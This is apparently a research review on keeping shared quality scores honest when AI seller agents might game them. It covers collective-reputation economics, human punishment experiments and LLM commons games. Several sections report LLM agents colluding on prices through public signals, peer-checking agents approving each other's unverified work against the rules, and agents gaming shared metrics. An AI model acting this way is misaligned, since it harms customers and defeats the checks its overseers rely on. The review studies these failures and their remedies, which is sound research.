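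Such threats have two further problems in large groups. With a hundred firms, one cheating firm lowers the shared reputation only from 9.09 to 9.00, which could be mistaken for ordinary variation. And each honest firm loses only 0.9 a year from that cheating, whereas carrying out a permanent punishment would eventually cost it nearly its whole profit of 49. The firms would therefore have a strong reason to call off the punishment, and a cheat could count on that. Winfree and McCluskey likewise doubt that trigger strategies suit large groups and prefer minimum standards for them. Ostrom's graduated sanctions spare the honest firms by punishing only the offender, but someone has to identify the offender first.

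### Apples that only had to look good

Winfree and McCluskey apply their model to apple growers in Washington State. An earlier study by Quagrainie, McCluskey and Loureiro used market data from 1996 to 1999 to estimate the reputation of Washington apples, and found it positive but declining. Apple prices had been low since the mid-1990s, and were lowest for Red Delicious, the state's most widely grown variety.

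The official grades rewarded colour, shape and size but gave little weight to taste and texture. Packers could have tested sugar with infrared light and firmness with sound, without damaging the fruit. The "Washington Apple" sticker showed only where an apple came from. Some large packing houses added their own stickers so buyers could trace the fruit to them. Smaller growers without their own stickers could spend less on quality and still sell under the state's name.

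The growers did try to make a rule. Apples stored for a long time can lose acid and crispness, so the industry persuaded the state legislature to ban most sales of the previous year's crop after 1 October. Evans Fruit, a packing company, sued on the grounds that the law was unconstitutional, and a county judge ruled in its favour in September 2002. The company could have sold its old apples to juice makers, but for much less money.

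The case is only suggestive evidence for the model. Reputation declined, as the model predicts for a large group without traceability, but four years of prices are not enough to distinguish free-riding from a shift in consumer preference towards newer varieties. The model also leaves out one cause, the grading system. Growers were competing on a metric that measured appearance, so even a strict minimum standard for colour and size would have done little for taste. Unlike the auditors of a welfare proxy, the apple industry at least had instruments that could measure something closer to eating quality.

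### When peers see more than the public

Producers often know much more about each other than their customers do. Growers, for example, notice when a neighbour picks too early. Saak (2011), in *Collective reputation, social norms, and participation*, models this as a repeated game in which customers see quality imperfectly, while each firm perfectly observes the effort of nearby peers. Under these conditions, a shared reputation can earn firms higher profits than separate reputations, because peer pressure makes customers' trust cheaper to maintain.

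The pressure comes from a threat much like the trigger strategy. *Not a Free Ride*, Saak's plain-language account for the International Food Policy Research Institute, explains that when firms catch one member shirking, the others can shirk in turn. Customers also abandon the brand for good if their trust falls below a certain level. Unlike in Winfree and McCluskey's version, peers can react before the group's reputation falls.

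Saak finds four conditions that favour larger groups: trade is frequent and public information spreads fast, the gain from shirking is small compared with the premium for quality, customers have precise information, and members can observe more of the group. AI agents may trade often, but they probably can't observe each other well, since one company's agent can't normally look inside another's. A marketplace could improve observation by requiring sellers to share logs of how they collect their questionnaires, although the logs would also reveal commercial secrets and make tricks easier to copy.

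Saak also finds that mandatory traceability can reduce both quality and welfare, even ignoring its cost. This is surprising because in Winfree and McCluskey's model, traceability gives a firm the full return on its own quality. Quality probably falls in Saak's model because peers who no longer share a reputation have less reason to watch each other. Whether this outweighs the firm's stronger incentive depends on how much peers know that the public does not. Traceability looks like the safer choice for sellers of heating repairs, who rarely see each other's work.

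In both models the firms are alike, so any rule that helps one helps all. *Collective Quality* (Fleckinger, Mimra and Zago, 2024) lets producers differ in how much good quality costs them. Experts or inspectors recognise some good products, and buyers judge the rest by the group's average. Suppose inspectors recognise half of all good products, a recognised product sells for 1, and an unrecognised one sells for the group's reputation. If that reputation is 0.8, a good product earns 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 more on average than a bad one. If free-riders have lowered the reputation to 0.4, the difference is 0.3, so the efficient producers try harder to stand out. Total quality under a shared name can therefore exceed what the same producers would deliver under separate names.

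However, the most efficient producers always prefer to leave the group, which tends to break up without internal payments. Fleckinger and colleagues propose a "bonus club", which collects a fee from members in advance and returns the money as bonuses on top of their market prices. The best agents might likewise abandon a shared metric if they could prove their quality by other means and stopped caring about the common score.

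### Who loses when a metric stops working

The analogy with a commons assumes that users suffer when the resource collapses, as fishers do. This is less certain for rated agents, as a small example shows.

Ten sellers share 100 orders. Five do good repairs, each worth 100 to the customer, and five do poor ones, each worth 40. While the score is informative, each good seller gets 15 orders and each poor seller gets 5, so the total benefit to customers is 75 × 100 + 25 × 40 = 8,500. Then gaming makes the score useless, and customers choose at random. Every seller gets 10 orders, and the total benefit falls to 50 × 100 + 50 × 40 = 7,000.

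The sellers still have 100 orders in total. A ranking only divides the business among them, so when it fails, each good seller loses five orders and each poor one gains five. Customers bear the whole loss of 1,500. The most capable tools lost share in much the same way in the markets of Tang and colleagues.

In this example, poor sellers' orders double when the score fails, so the failure would hurt them only if distrust drove away enough buyers to cut total orders by more than half. If poor sellers hold half the votes on how to run the score, they can block any reform that needs a majority.

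In *Reputational Externality and Self-Regulation*, Evans and Guinnane (2005) examine whether two groups of producers with different costs gain from a common regulator. Customers will believe in a common standard only if the groups are not too different and if producing more units makes each further unit cheaper. Where the common standard works, the group with the higher cost of quality gains more than the group with the lower cost, and a small group gains more than a large one. So an agent that supports a shared standard may not want it to separate good work from bad. Evans and Guinnane add that where common regulation can't improve quality, it is natural to suspect that compulsory licensing serves to restrict competition.

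Like the equally skilled gamers in the earlier example, all ten sellers could save money by agreeing not to game the score. They could save even more by also agreeing not to compete on real quality. The two agreements would look much alike from outside, because under both the sellers put less effort into raising their scores and their costs fall. Customers gain from the agreement on gaming only if it makes the score more informative, and they lose from the agreement on quality.

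### When self-governance becomes collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) uses "AI collusion" to mean unwanted cooperation between AI systems, and notes that "collusion" generally refers to secretive cooperation at others' expense. The parties may communicate with each other (explicit collusion) or adapt to each other without communicating (tacit collusion). By this definition, sellers who agree to drop an embarrassing question from the questionnaire are colluding, even if they also police fake reviews.

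To govern itself, a group must know its members, watch them and punish those who break its rules, and a cartel must do much the same to collude. Winfree and McCluskey compare their trigger strategy to a "quality cartel". *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) lists the boundary problem, which is how to tell beneficial cooperation from harmful collusion, among the open problems of policing AI agents.

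Courts have struggled with this boundary too. *The Antitrust of Reputation Mechanisms* (Richman, 2009) describes New York's diamond dealers, who settle disputes through a club with about 1,800 members and refuse to trade with anyone who ignores its judgments. This keeps dealers honest where courts can't, because a thief can carry diamonds abroad in a pocket. The refusal to trade is also a group boycott, which American antitrust law has traditionally treated as illegal in itself. In 1941 a federal court in California ruled against a boycott by a fishermen's group, although the legal scholar Jonathan Adler later argued that limiting the catch helped conserve the fish. Richman wants judges to weigh the benefits of such arrangements against their harms, which in the diamond trade have included punishing efficient newcomers and securing profits for the industry's leaders. Sellers who jointly excluded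 gamers from a marketplace could expect the same scrutiny, which would sometimes be justified.

LLM agents can end up charging more than the competitive price without being told to collude. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), Keppo, Li and colleagues had agents based on the model DeepSeek-R1 set prices repeatedly. The agents saw their own sales and profits but not the formula for demand. Two patient agents settled about 22 per cent above the competitive price. This excess shrank to 10 per cent when one agent considered only the short run, and to 7 per cent when one had less data. The excess was 36 per cent with three sellers, 11 per cent with four and 3 per cent with five. Pairing a larger model with a smaller one made almost no difference, because the smaller one followed the larger one's lead. These results suggest that a market with a hundred varied sellers is fairly safe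 from tacit price-fixing, but that a market where three large companies run most of the agents is not.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) also reports collusion among groups of Claude agents. *你的AI可能“抱团”骗你？* (冷眸, 2026), a detailed Chinese summary of the study, says agents could reach collusive prices through public signals, without talking to each other directly. A published score is a public signal, so competitors might use it to coordinate as well as to compete.

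High prices may have another explanation, though. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, point out that a cartel lasts only if its members punish cheats. They tested for punishment by copying a running market, forcing one agent in the copy to cut its price by 10 per cent, and comparing its rival's next moves in the two versions. Of nine pricing agents that ran on prompts alone, only GPT-5.2 punished the cut, and it reached cartel-like prices in two of eight sessions. Many of the others followed crude rules, such as anchoring on the size of the numbers in the prompt, and agents often wrote about price wars that they never carried out.

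Customers pay the higher price whatever its cause, as Keppo and colleagues stress, but agents that don't punish cheats will find it hard to keep a deliberate cartel together, and just as hard to protect a shared metric. Tran and Yu found that training can change this. A small model that practised against a cheating rival learned to match its price cuts. In four of nine training runs, copies of that model then enforced high prices on each other, though only against fairly large cuts.

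### Agents that wave each other's work through

Peer monitoring among LLM agents also has a more direct weakness, because the agents may approve work without making the required check. In an experiment by Shi and colleagues (2026), which Luo, Fu and colleagues (2026) take up in *PROVE*, two agents each complete a task and then check the other's work, ten times in a row. The rule allows an agent to accept the work only after reading the other's complete log. But the logs run to thousands of characters and the messages can hold only about a thousand, so an agent that follows the rule must always reject the work. Across ten models, the agents began to accept each other's work without the log in 93.6 per cent of runs.

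The incentives explain why. A verdict earns 10 points if it matches the truth, and the peer's work is correct about 87 per cent of the time. Accepting blindly therefore earns 8.7 points on average, while following the rule earns 1.3. Calling this collusion is a little harsh, since the agents could not have both followed the rule and scored well. But sellers' agents that audited each other's scores would have the same incentive, because most audits find nothing wrong, so an agent that always approves is usually right.

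Heavier penalties for approving bad work are a weak remedy. Luo and colleagues consider a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one, with an extra penalty of λ for accepting faulty work. If a peer is right with probability p, an agent gains by accepting its work blindly unless λ is at least (4p − 2)/(1 − p). The penalty needed therefore rises as peers become more competent, from about 11 when they are right 87 per cent of the time to 196 when they are right 99 per cent of the time.

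Luo and colleagues instead trained a model by rewarding verdicts according to the evidence behind them. An agent without the log gets 0 for rejecting work and −1 for accepting it, even if the work is correct. On new tasks, this training reduced how often both agents accepted work without evidence, from 65 per cent of episodes to 1 per cent, with no detectable loss in the quality of their own work.

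Once the habit has formed, it is hard to break from outside. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) told pairs of agents from three model families that the reward had stopped, but they still approved each other's unverified work in 56, 100 and 97 per cent of episodes. A fresh partner refused to join in, but the habit often re-formed with the newcomer while the reward continued. Wiping both agents' memories ended it, and so did letting them send complete logs. With the logs, they accepted only 2 of 135 pieces of work that Cahyono had deliberately made faulty. Checkers can do the job when they get the evidence, but they soon stop trying if they have to take a competitor's word for it. The result with logs suggests that Saak's argument depends heavily on the assumption that peers can see each other's effort.

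Competition among the checkers can make the problem worse. *When Reviews Gate Access* (2026) simulates peer review and finds that reviewers become competitors when review scores decide who gets access. Collusion and sabotage then reinforce each other, and tying eligibility to past acceptances favours those who already have access.

### Giving outsiders a veto

One reply is that sellers need not govern alone. They could monitor each other and propose changes to the formula, while buyers or an independent body could inspect the evidence and veto the changes. In the ten-seller example, customers would then refuse to drop the question about whether the boiler still works a month later, however many sellers voted to drop it.

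Experiments offer some support for outside enforcement. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) had pairs of LLM agents run competing firms that chose how much of several goods to produce. Left alone, half of the pairs colluded severely, typically by dividing the market between them. A written ban in their prompts made no reliable difference. When a program outside the agents' control monitored public market results and applied sanctions from a published list, severe collusion fell to 5.6 per cent. However, the collusion in this experiment was visible in public results, and gaming a welfare proxy may leave no such trace.

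Another proposal is to require outside certification before AI agents may make market decisions. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) defends this against the objection that collusion in laboratories results from artificial settings. It argues that real markets also have features that help colluders, such as a stable set of competitors and predictable seasons. It adds that the law tolerates tacit collusion among people on the assumption that it is difficult and unstable, but that this assumption may not hold for machines. Keppo and colleagues' results with five sellers suggest that it still holds in some markets.

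A veto can stop sellers from rewriting the formula, but it can't make them report each other, and a score may become less reliable even if its rules stay the same. Outsiders also have a free-riding problem. In the ten-seller example, each customer loses 15 on average when the score fails, while each poor seller's business doubles, so the sellers are more likely to take part when someone proposes a change. The readers are also not always the people whose welfare is at stake. If a landlord's agent chooses the heating company, the landlord holds the veto, but the tenants are the ones affected by a bad choice.

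## Experiments with people: sanctions, communication and hidden cheating

Much of the confidence in sanctions and self-made rules comes from laboratory experiments in which people, usually students, play for small amounts of real money. Most use either a common-pool game, in which each player decides how much to take from a shared resource, or a public goods game, in which each player decides how much to give to a shared project. A seller that refrains from gaming a score is much like a player who takes less or gives more, because it bears the whole loss while others get most of the benefit.

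### Talking and fining

In *Covenants with and without a Sword* (Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, 1992), players in a common-pool game divided tokens between a market with a fixed return and one in which every token invested lowered the return for everyone else. Some groups could talk, once or repeatedly, but nothing enforced their agreements. Others could not talk but could pay to fine each other. A third set talked once and could then impose fines. Talk alone raised earnings considerably. Fines alone helped much less, because the fees and fines used up what the groups gained. Groups that agreed on both a plan and fines for breaking it did best.

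Later work favours talk even more clearly. In a more realistic common-pool experiment by Ostrom and others, talking greatly improved the players' joint results, and the benefit lasted after they could no longer talk. Costly fines did not increase the harvest. In *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance*, Cason and Gangadharan (2016) also found that fines raised neither cooperation nor yield, whether or not players could talk, and that informal agreements worked significantly better.

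Fines have a better record in the simpler public goods game. In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 1999), four players each received 20 tokens per round. Every token given to a shared project returned 0.4 tokens to each of the four, so the giver lost 0.6 while the group gained 0.6. If all four gave everything, each would end the round with 32 tokens, compared with 20 if nobody gave anything. In some versions, players saw what the others had given and could then pay to reduce the others' earnings. Without this option, between 53 and 75 per cent of players gave nothing in the tenth and last round. With it, average contributions stayed between 50 and 95 per cent of the 20 tokens, and where the same four people stayed together, 82.5 per cent gave everything in the last round.

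Ostrom and colleagues' players had a selfish reason to punish, because they stayed in the same group for an unknown number of rounds and knew each other's records. Fehr and Gächter removed this reason and found that players still punished free-riders they would almost certainly never meet again, which they attribute to anger. Software has no obvious counterpart to this anger, though Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026), in *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, have run 41 language models through similar games.

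Cason and Gangadharan point out that the evidence for punishment's success comes from games with linear payoffs, in which a token always brings the same return, however much the others give. A shared score is probably closer to their nonlinear game, because the profit from gaming shrinks as readers lose faith in the score. Communication therefore looks like the more promising remedy. But competing sellers can also use it to form cartels, so a marketplace may have reason to restrict it.

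Punishment also costs both the punisher and the punished money, and in short games these losses tend to exceed the gains from better cooperation. Gächter, Renner and Sefton (2008) let groups play for 50 rounds and found that the option to punish raised earnings in the long run. After roughly the first ten rounds, the threat was usually enough, so players seldom had to punish.

People may accept sanctions voluntarily once they have seen them work. Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach (2006) let players choose repeatedly between a group with sanctions and one without. Most avoided the sanctions at first, but almost everyone eventually moved to the group that had them, where contributions were high. Honest sellers might likewise move to a marketplace with stricter rules. In another experiment, *Information-sensitive Leviathans* (Nicklisch, Grechenig and Thöni, 2016), players tended to prefer punishing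 each other directly when contributions were visible, but favoured a central authority when contributions were hard to observe.

### Punishing the cooperators

Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Simon Gächter (2008) ran the public goods game with 16 groups of participants from different societies. In some places, players often punished people who had contributed at least as much as they did, which researchers call antisocial punishment. It was rare among students in Bonn, but where it was common, the option to punish did little to increase cooperation. Revenge is one likely motive, since a free-rider who has just been punished may suspect the most generous players of doing it.

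In any system where sellers can report or fine each other, those who game the metric can use the same sanctions against honest sellers. A seller that sends its questionnaires early could file complaints against the honest competitor most likely to expose it. The harm goes beyond the fine, because in these experiments contributors who are punished tend to give less in the next round.

### When the record is sometimes wrong

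In most of the experiments described so far, players saw exactly what each of the others had done before deciding whether to punish them. A score that can be gamed doesn't show what each agent did. *Imperfect public monitoring with costly punishment* (Ambrus and Greiner, 2011) tested how much accurate information matters, with 339 people in groups of three. In each of 50 rounds, a player either kept 20 points or contributed them all, which gave each group member 10 points. In three of the experiment's six versions, the public record showed one contribution in ten as "no contribution", as players knew. Some groups could not punish, while in others each point a player spent on punishment took three points (regular) or six (strong) from the person punished.

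| Punishment | Average contribution, exact record | Average contribution, with errors | Earnings per round, exact record | Earnings per round, with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.6 | 4.0 | 22.8 | 22.0 |
| Regular | 12.4 | 9.6 | 23.7 | 19.1 |
| Strong | 17.6 | 16.0 | 25.5 | 23.5 |

With an exact record, harsher punishment raised both cooperation and earnings. When the record contained errors, regular punishment still more than doubled contributions, but players earned 19.1 points a round, less than the 20 they would have had if nobody had contributed or punished. The drop from 22.0 to 19.1 is significant in Ambrus and Greiner's regression but not in a simpler rank test, so its size is uncertain. Strong punishment restored most of the cooperation and left players about as well off as no punishment did.

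The figures also imply that as punishment becomes more effective, a larger share of the people it threatens are innocent. With regular punishment, players contributed 48 per cent of the time, and about 8 per cent of the "no contribution" records were false. With strong punishment, they contributed 80 per cent of the time, and about 29 per cent of these records were false. The effect is greatest with a fine that stops all gaming, because inspectors then fine only honest agents.

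Grechenig, Nicklisch and Thöni (2010), in *Punishment Despite Reasonable Doubt*, varied the amount of error instead. Their 192 players played ten rounds in groups of four and could contribute any amount up to 20. They saw signals of each other's contributions that were right 100, 90 or 50 per cent of the time, and a wrong signal was a random number. Players punished more often when the evidence was poor, although Grechenig and colleagues had expected them to punish less.

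| Signals correct | Punishment | Average contribution | How often players punished | Share of possible gain, rounds 1–5 | Share of possible gain, rounds 6–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Yes | 16.8 | 12.8% | 42% | 69% |
| 90% | Yes | 16.4 | 17.5% | 48% | 44% |
| 50% | Yes | 11.3 | 25.2% | 12% | 8% |
| 50% | No | 8.8 | – | 54% | 34% |
| 100% | No | 9.2 | – | 55% | 37% |

The last row comes from Herrmann and colleagues' sessions in the same laboratory. An error rate of 10 per cent hardly affected contributions. But groups with accurate signals did much better in the second half, once the threat of punishment had taken effect, while those with the 10 per cent error rate did not. When signals were right only half the time, groups with the option to punish ended up far worse off than groups without it, even though they could have chosen not to use it.

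Grechenig and colleagues conclude that high standards of proof are worth having even if many offenders escape punishment. Players tended to choose moderate penalties when the evidence was moderately good. Grechenig and colleagues advise against this, and recommend the full sanction if the evidence justifies it and no sanction otherwise.

Ostrom's graduated sanctions can fit this advice because they grow with repeated offences, which are better evidence than a single offence. If errors are random and affect one record in ten, an honest player gets two bad records in a row only 1 per cent of the time. Players in these two experiments couldn't wait for a second bad record, because the computer shuffled their identities every round. A register of sellers would make waiting possible. It would not help a company that gets poor scores every month because it works mostly on old boilers, since those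 errors aren't random.

### Votes, single judges and better evidence

Letting the group vote on punishment can prevent some of the damage. In *Individual, Dictator, and Democratic punishment in public good games*, Ambrus and Greiner (2019) had 480 people play in groups of five. Each player could keep 50 points or contribute them all, which gave every member 15 points. Under individual punishment, a player could spend 5 points to take 15 from another. Under majority voting, if at least three of the other four voted to punish a member, that member lost 60 points and each of the four lost 5, however they had voted. Average earnings per round were 53.7 points with individual punishment and 65.2 with voting. When the record misreported one contribution in ten, they were 50.9 with individual punishment and 58.0 with voting.

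Voting helped mainly because majorities almost never punished anyone whose record showed a contribution. A spiteful player could still vote against a cooperator but rarely found two allies. But the voters all saw the same record, so a vote could not protect a contributor whose record was wrong, and the voting groups still lost about 7 points a round to errors. A panel of sellers judging complaints would have the same weakness if it relied on the faulty questionnaires. Ambrus and Greiner also mention an experiment by Van Miltenburg and colleagues in which players met new partners every round and voting produced less cooperation than individual punishment. Markets with a high turnover of sellers may be more like that experiment.

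In a third version of the voting experiment, the computer picked one member at random to decide each punishment for the whole group, and earnings fell to 49.6 points, or 45.9 with errors. *Monopolizing sanctioning power under noise eliminates perverse punishment* (Fischer et al., 2016) found that giving one player the sole power to punish ended the punishment of cooperators but did not increase cooperation.

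Better evidence is the more direct remedy, and people will pay for it if it is cheap. Nicklisch, Putterman and Thöni (2019), in *Trigger-Happy or Precisionist?*, gave 240 players signals that were right half the time and offered to sell them better ones. Perfect signals cost about 2 per cent of a player's endowment for the round in one version of the experiment and 9 per cent in the other. Hardly anyone paid half as much for signals that were 75 per cent accurate. Players who had bought information punished somebody in 45 per cent of rounds, compared with 14 per cent for those who had not, so most people who chose not to check did not punish either. This qualifies Grechenig and colleagues' finding that people punish regardless of doubt.

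Groups facing the lower price achieved about 31 percentage points more of the possible gain from cooperation, but the players who paid for information tended to earn less than the rest of their group. The same free-riding problem arises when somebody has to audit a score. Knowing the truth also didn't stop antisocial punishment. For many welfare proxies, nobody can sell information this accurate.

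### Marking down a rival's work

In most of these games the computer makes the errors, but Jeffrey Carpenter, Peter Matthews and John Schirm (2010) studied errors that people make on purpose. Their participants prepared letters for posting and then assessed one another's output. When the best performer would win a bonus and peers' assessments counted towards pay, participants marked their rivals down. They also worked less because they expected the same treatment, although the competition was meant to increase effort.

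This is closer to a shared score than the public goods game is, because the players themselves corrupt the measure. It also suggests that sellers may stop doing good work if it no longer leads to a good score, a harm that models of gaming leave out when they treat quality as fixed.

### From three players to a hundred sellers

The temptation to cheat is weaker in the laboratory than in a large market. In most of these public goods games, a player got back 30 to 50 per cent of what they gave. In the hypothetical heating market, a seller gets back, through the score's credibility, only 3 per cent of the profit it gives up by not gaming. Most of the games also had groups of only three to five players. Punishment that sustains cooperation in such small groups might therefore achieve much less among a hundred sellers.

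Gaming a score also produces a different kind of error from the one in both of Ambrus and Greiner's experiments. It makes a free-rider look like a contributor, whereas the experimental errors could only make a contributor look like a free-rider. Ambrus and Greiner report that Markussen, Putterman and Tyran (2016) found that the two kinds of error undermine cooperation to a similar extent. Low detection rates are also a problem, since Sousa (2010) found that a sanctioning system does not promote cooperation if free-riding is seldom punished. In the laboratory, the computer errs at a fixed rate that everyone knows, whereas an agent that games a score can look for the trick inspectors are least likely to notice.

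Laboratory players also know the payoff rules and can often see how the whole group is doing. *Cooperation through collective punishment and participation* (Duell et al., 2023), for example, gave players unreliable signals about individuals but showed them the group's exact total output, so the group could commit to punishing everyone if the total fell short of a target. Sellers who share a welfare proxy cannot observe even the group's total, because a rise in the average score may only reflect gaming.

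Finally, only group members benefit from cooperation in these games, which are designed so that full cooperation is best for all of them. The experiments have no customers, so they can't show how often a group that has learned to cooperate would cooperate at its customers' expense.

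## Experiments with AI agents that share a resource

Researchers have also run commons games with LLM agents. The best known is the Governance of the Commons Simulation (GovSim), which Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) presented in *Cooperate or Collapse*. The agents share a lake of fish, a pasture or a river used by factories, with the same arithmetic in each case. *Theory of Scene* (2026), which reuses the game, describes the rules. In each of up to 12 rounds, every agent privately decides how much to take from a pool of up to 100 units, and whatever remains then doubles, up to that limit. The pool collapses if it falls below 5 units. Each agent is prompted to maximise its own long-run harvest.

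A group can take 50 units a round from a full pool of 100 indefinitely, but the margin for error is small. If five agents each take 12 units instead of 10, they leave 40, which double to 80. In the second round they leave 20, which double to 40, and in the third they empty the pool.

Most 2024 models exhausted the resource, and even the best had a survival rate below 54 per cent. Piatti and colleagues attribute most failures to the models' inability to work out how their actions would affect the group in the long run. Agents did better when they could talk between rounds, and also when they considered what would happen if everyone took as much as they were about to take, a form of moral reasoning called universalization.

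*Reproducibility Study* (Silverio et al., 2026) repeated the experiments with newer small models. One with only 14 billion parameters sustained the resource, so doing so no longer requires one of the largest models. Universalization helped again, but mainly because the hint contained numbers. An agent that knows how many fish each agent can safely take has little need for a moral principle. Sellers who share a score have no such number, because nobody can tell them how much gaming the score can withstand.

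Newer models still fail often. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, gave eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Mistral Large 3, a fishery with the same growth rule. Each of the five agents also needed seven fish a round to survive. A full lake could supply 50 fish a round and the group needed 35, but all five agents survived 12 rounds in only 52.5 per cent of runs. The strongest models of late 2026, which were not among the eight, may do better. Tuoti (2026), in *MASTOC-LLM*, had three agents keep cows on a common pasture to see whether they would develop monitoring and graduated sanctions unprompted. Preliminary runs with models such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-mini showed four recurring patterns of collapse.

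### When nothing restrains the agents

Group size matters a great deal, as Hardin's arithmetic predicts. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, studied anonymous agents that could neither talk to nor punish each other. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to describe strategies in words and then turn them into code, which made it practical to test groups of up to 256 agents. They requested a selfish strategy in half the prompts and one that served the group in the other half.

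Willis and colleagues simulated 512 users to find out which kind would spread. Each user picked a model and an attitude, and tended to copy users with higher earnings. The users' agents played three games in groups of 4 or 64: a public goods game, a common-pool game with a stock that regrows, and a collective risk game, in which the group avoids a disaster only if at least half its members contribute. The table gives the results after about 2,000 generations of copying, averaged over 100 runs. Efficiency runs from 0, the lowest total payoff possible in the game, to 100, the highest.

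| Game | Efficiency, groups of 4 | Efficiency, groups of 64 | Users with group-minded prompts, groups of 4 | Users with group-minded prompts, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65 | 4 | 40% | 11% |
| Collective risk | 57 | 23 | 18% | 9% |
| Common pool | 91 | 15 | 56% | 19% |

In the public goods game, an agent that contributes 1 unit gets back 2 units divided by the size of the group, which is 0.5 units in a group of 4 and 0.03 in a group of 64. A seller in the heating market who doesn't game the score gets back almost exactly the same share as an agent in the group of 64, so the market's incentives are close to those of that group, where cooperation nearly vanished.

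Large groups can do well if all their members have the right instructions. In the common-pool game, groups made up entirely of Claude's or GPT's group-minded strategies achieved high efficiency at every group size, although Gemini's reached only about half the maximum in groups of 64. But users who copy the highest earners drop these group-minded strategies. Real users may be slower to switch, and agents that can revise their strategies might respond differently, so the direction of the effect is more informative than the percentages.

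Small groups can fail too, even when their members' own future depends on the resource. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues had four copies of one model manage the electricity of four users, who had a surplus by day and a shortage at night. After using these surpluses, the four still needed 11 kilowatt-hours per round from a shared reserve, which held up to 60 and refilled fastest when half full. The researchers prompted each agent to keep its own supply going throughout the run, and warned that heavy use could reduce the reserve's capacity for everyone.

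GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3 all kept the reserve in good condition as long as it could refill by 11 kilowatt-hours or more per round. When it could refill by at most 9.2 kilowatt-hours, it almost ran out in 29 of 30 runs. The agents could have prevented this by cutting their flexible demand or contributing more of their daytime surplus. Instead, they covered their needs early on and had to buy emergency power from the grid later, with more than 93 per cent of these purchases falling in the second half of the run.

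Selfishness explains this result only if the agents were also impatient. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that purely self-interested users would preserve the reserve if they valued each round at 95 per cent of the one before, but would drain it at 90 per cent. The models behaved as if they used a value of about 90 to 92 per cent, so they were impatient in effect, although their instructions concerned the whole run. A seller that wants its agent to protect a score's long-term credibility may have to do more than tell it to think ahead.

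### Agents that can reward and punish

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, let LLM agents choose between a group with sanctions and one without, as Gürerk and colleagues had done with people. Seven agents played a public goods game for 15 rounds. Each received 20 tokens per round to keep or contribute, and the game multiplied contributions by 1.6 before sharing them equally within each group. In the group with sanctions, an agent could spend a token to give another agent one token or take three away. The agents saw everyone's exact past contributions, but under names that changed every round. If all contributed everything, each would earn 52 tokens per round, compared with 40 if nobody contributed.

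| Model | Average contribution (of 20) | Share of choices for the group with sanctions | Average earnings per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 58.9% | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 12.6 | 70.5% | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 42.9% | 43.7 |
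| o1-preview | 9.2 | 47.6% | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 39.8 |

People in the original experiment contributed 18.3 tokens on average. The first four models in the table answer without a long chain of reasoning, and the others are reasoning models. Agents based on o1-mini contributed 5 tokens or fewer in 69 per cent of cases, but agents based on the first four models never contributed so little.

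People punished more often than they rewarded, but among the conventional models, GPT-4o never punished, and Llama and DeepSeek rarely did. This kept their losses down, because a reward only moves a token from one agent to another, while a punishment destroys four. The most active punisher, o3-mini at high effort, earned less than it would have if nobody had contributed or punished, as did some groups of people. Among sellers, however, a habit of rewarding each other could easily turn into trading praise.

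Evidence is mixed on whether reasoning makes models worse at cooperating. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that it does, but in their own table o3-mini contributed more as its reasoning effort rose. In the energy experiment, greater reasoning effort cut Gemini's average shortfall below the reserve's most productive level from 46 to 10 per cent, while GPT and Grok did not improve. The type of game may explain part of the difference. An agent that thinks carefully finds that contributing in a public goods game loses it money, but it may find that it benefits from restraint when it draws on a stock it will need again. A score shared by four large sellers resembles such a stock, but with a hundred sellers each one's share of the damage is so small that better reasoning would probably lead to more gaming.

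A sanction that is slightly too small may achieve nothing. In *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents*, Qian (2026) had 20 copies of Claude Opus 4.8 choose repeatedly among 16 positions. The intended position carried a bonus that represented control, while a competing reward peaked at another position. When the bonus exceeded the competing peak, all the agents settled on the intended position in every run. When it was much smaller, they gathered at or near the competing peak. At bonus sizes between these, the whole population went one way or the other by chance.

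The simpler gaming example in the theory has the same kind of threshold, at a fine of 9.5. Qian's agents were copies of one model, saw the exact payoffs and earned a little extra for staying together, all of which make sudden shifts more likely. A market with agents from many developers might respond more gradually.

### Norms and leaders

A group may need fewer sanctions if its members agree on what is acceptable. Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, tested this with agents that had no table of payoffs and had to learn from experience how their fishing affected their wealth and the fish stock. The agents could see the actions and results of a few randomly chosen peers, imitate the successful ones, and pay to punish another agent. At the end of each round, every agent proposed a norm in plain language,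 and the group voted on which to adopt. Each group had ten agents, and each setting had ten runs of up to 50 rounds.

The seven models differed widely in how long their groups lasted. Where fish grew back quickly, groups based on DeepSeek-R1 often lasted close to the full 50 rounds, while those based on GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 usually lasted about 30. Some groups with altruistic starting norms failed because they fished too little and a member starved. A marketplace could likewise require too much restraint by banning ordinary ways of asking customers for feedback.

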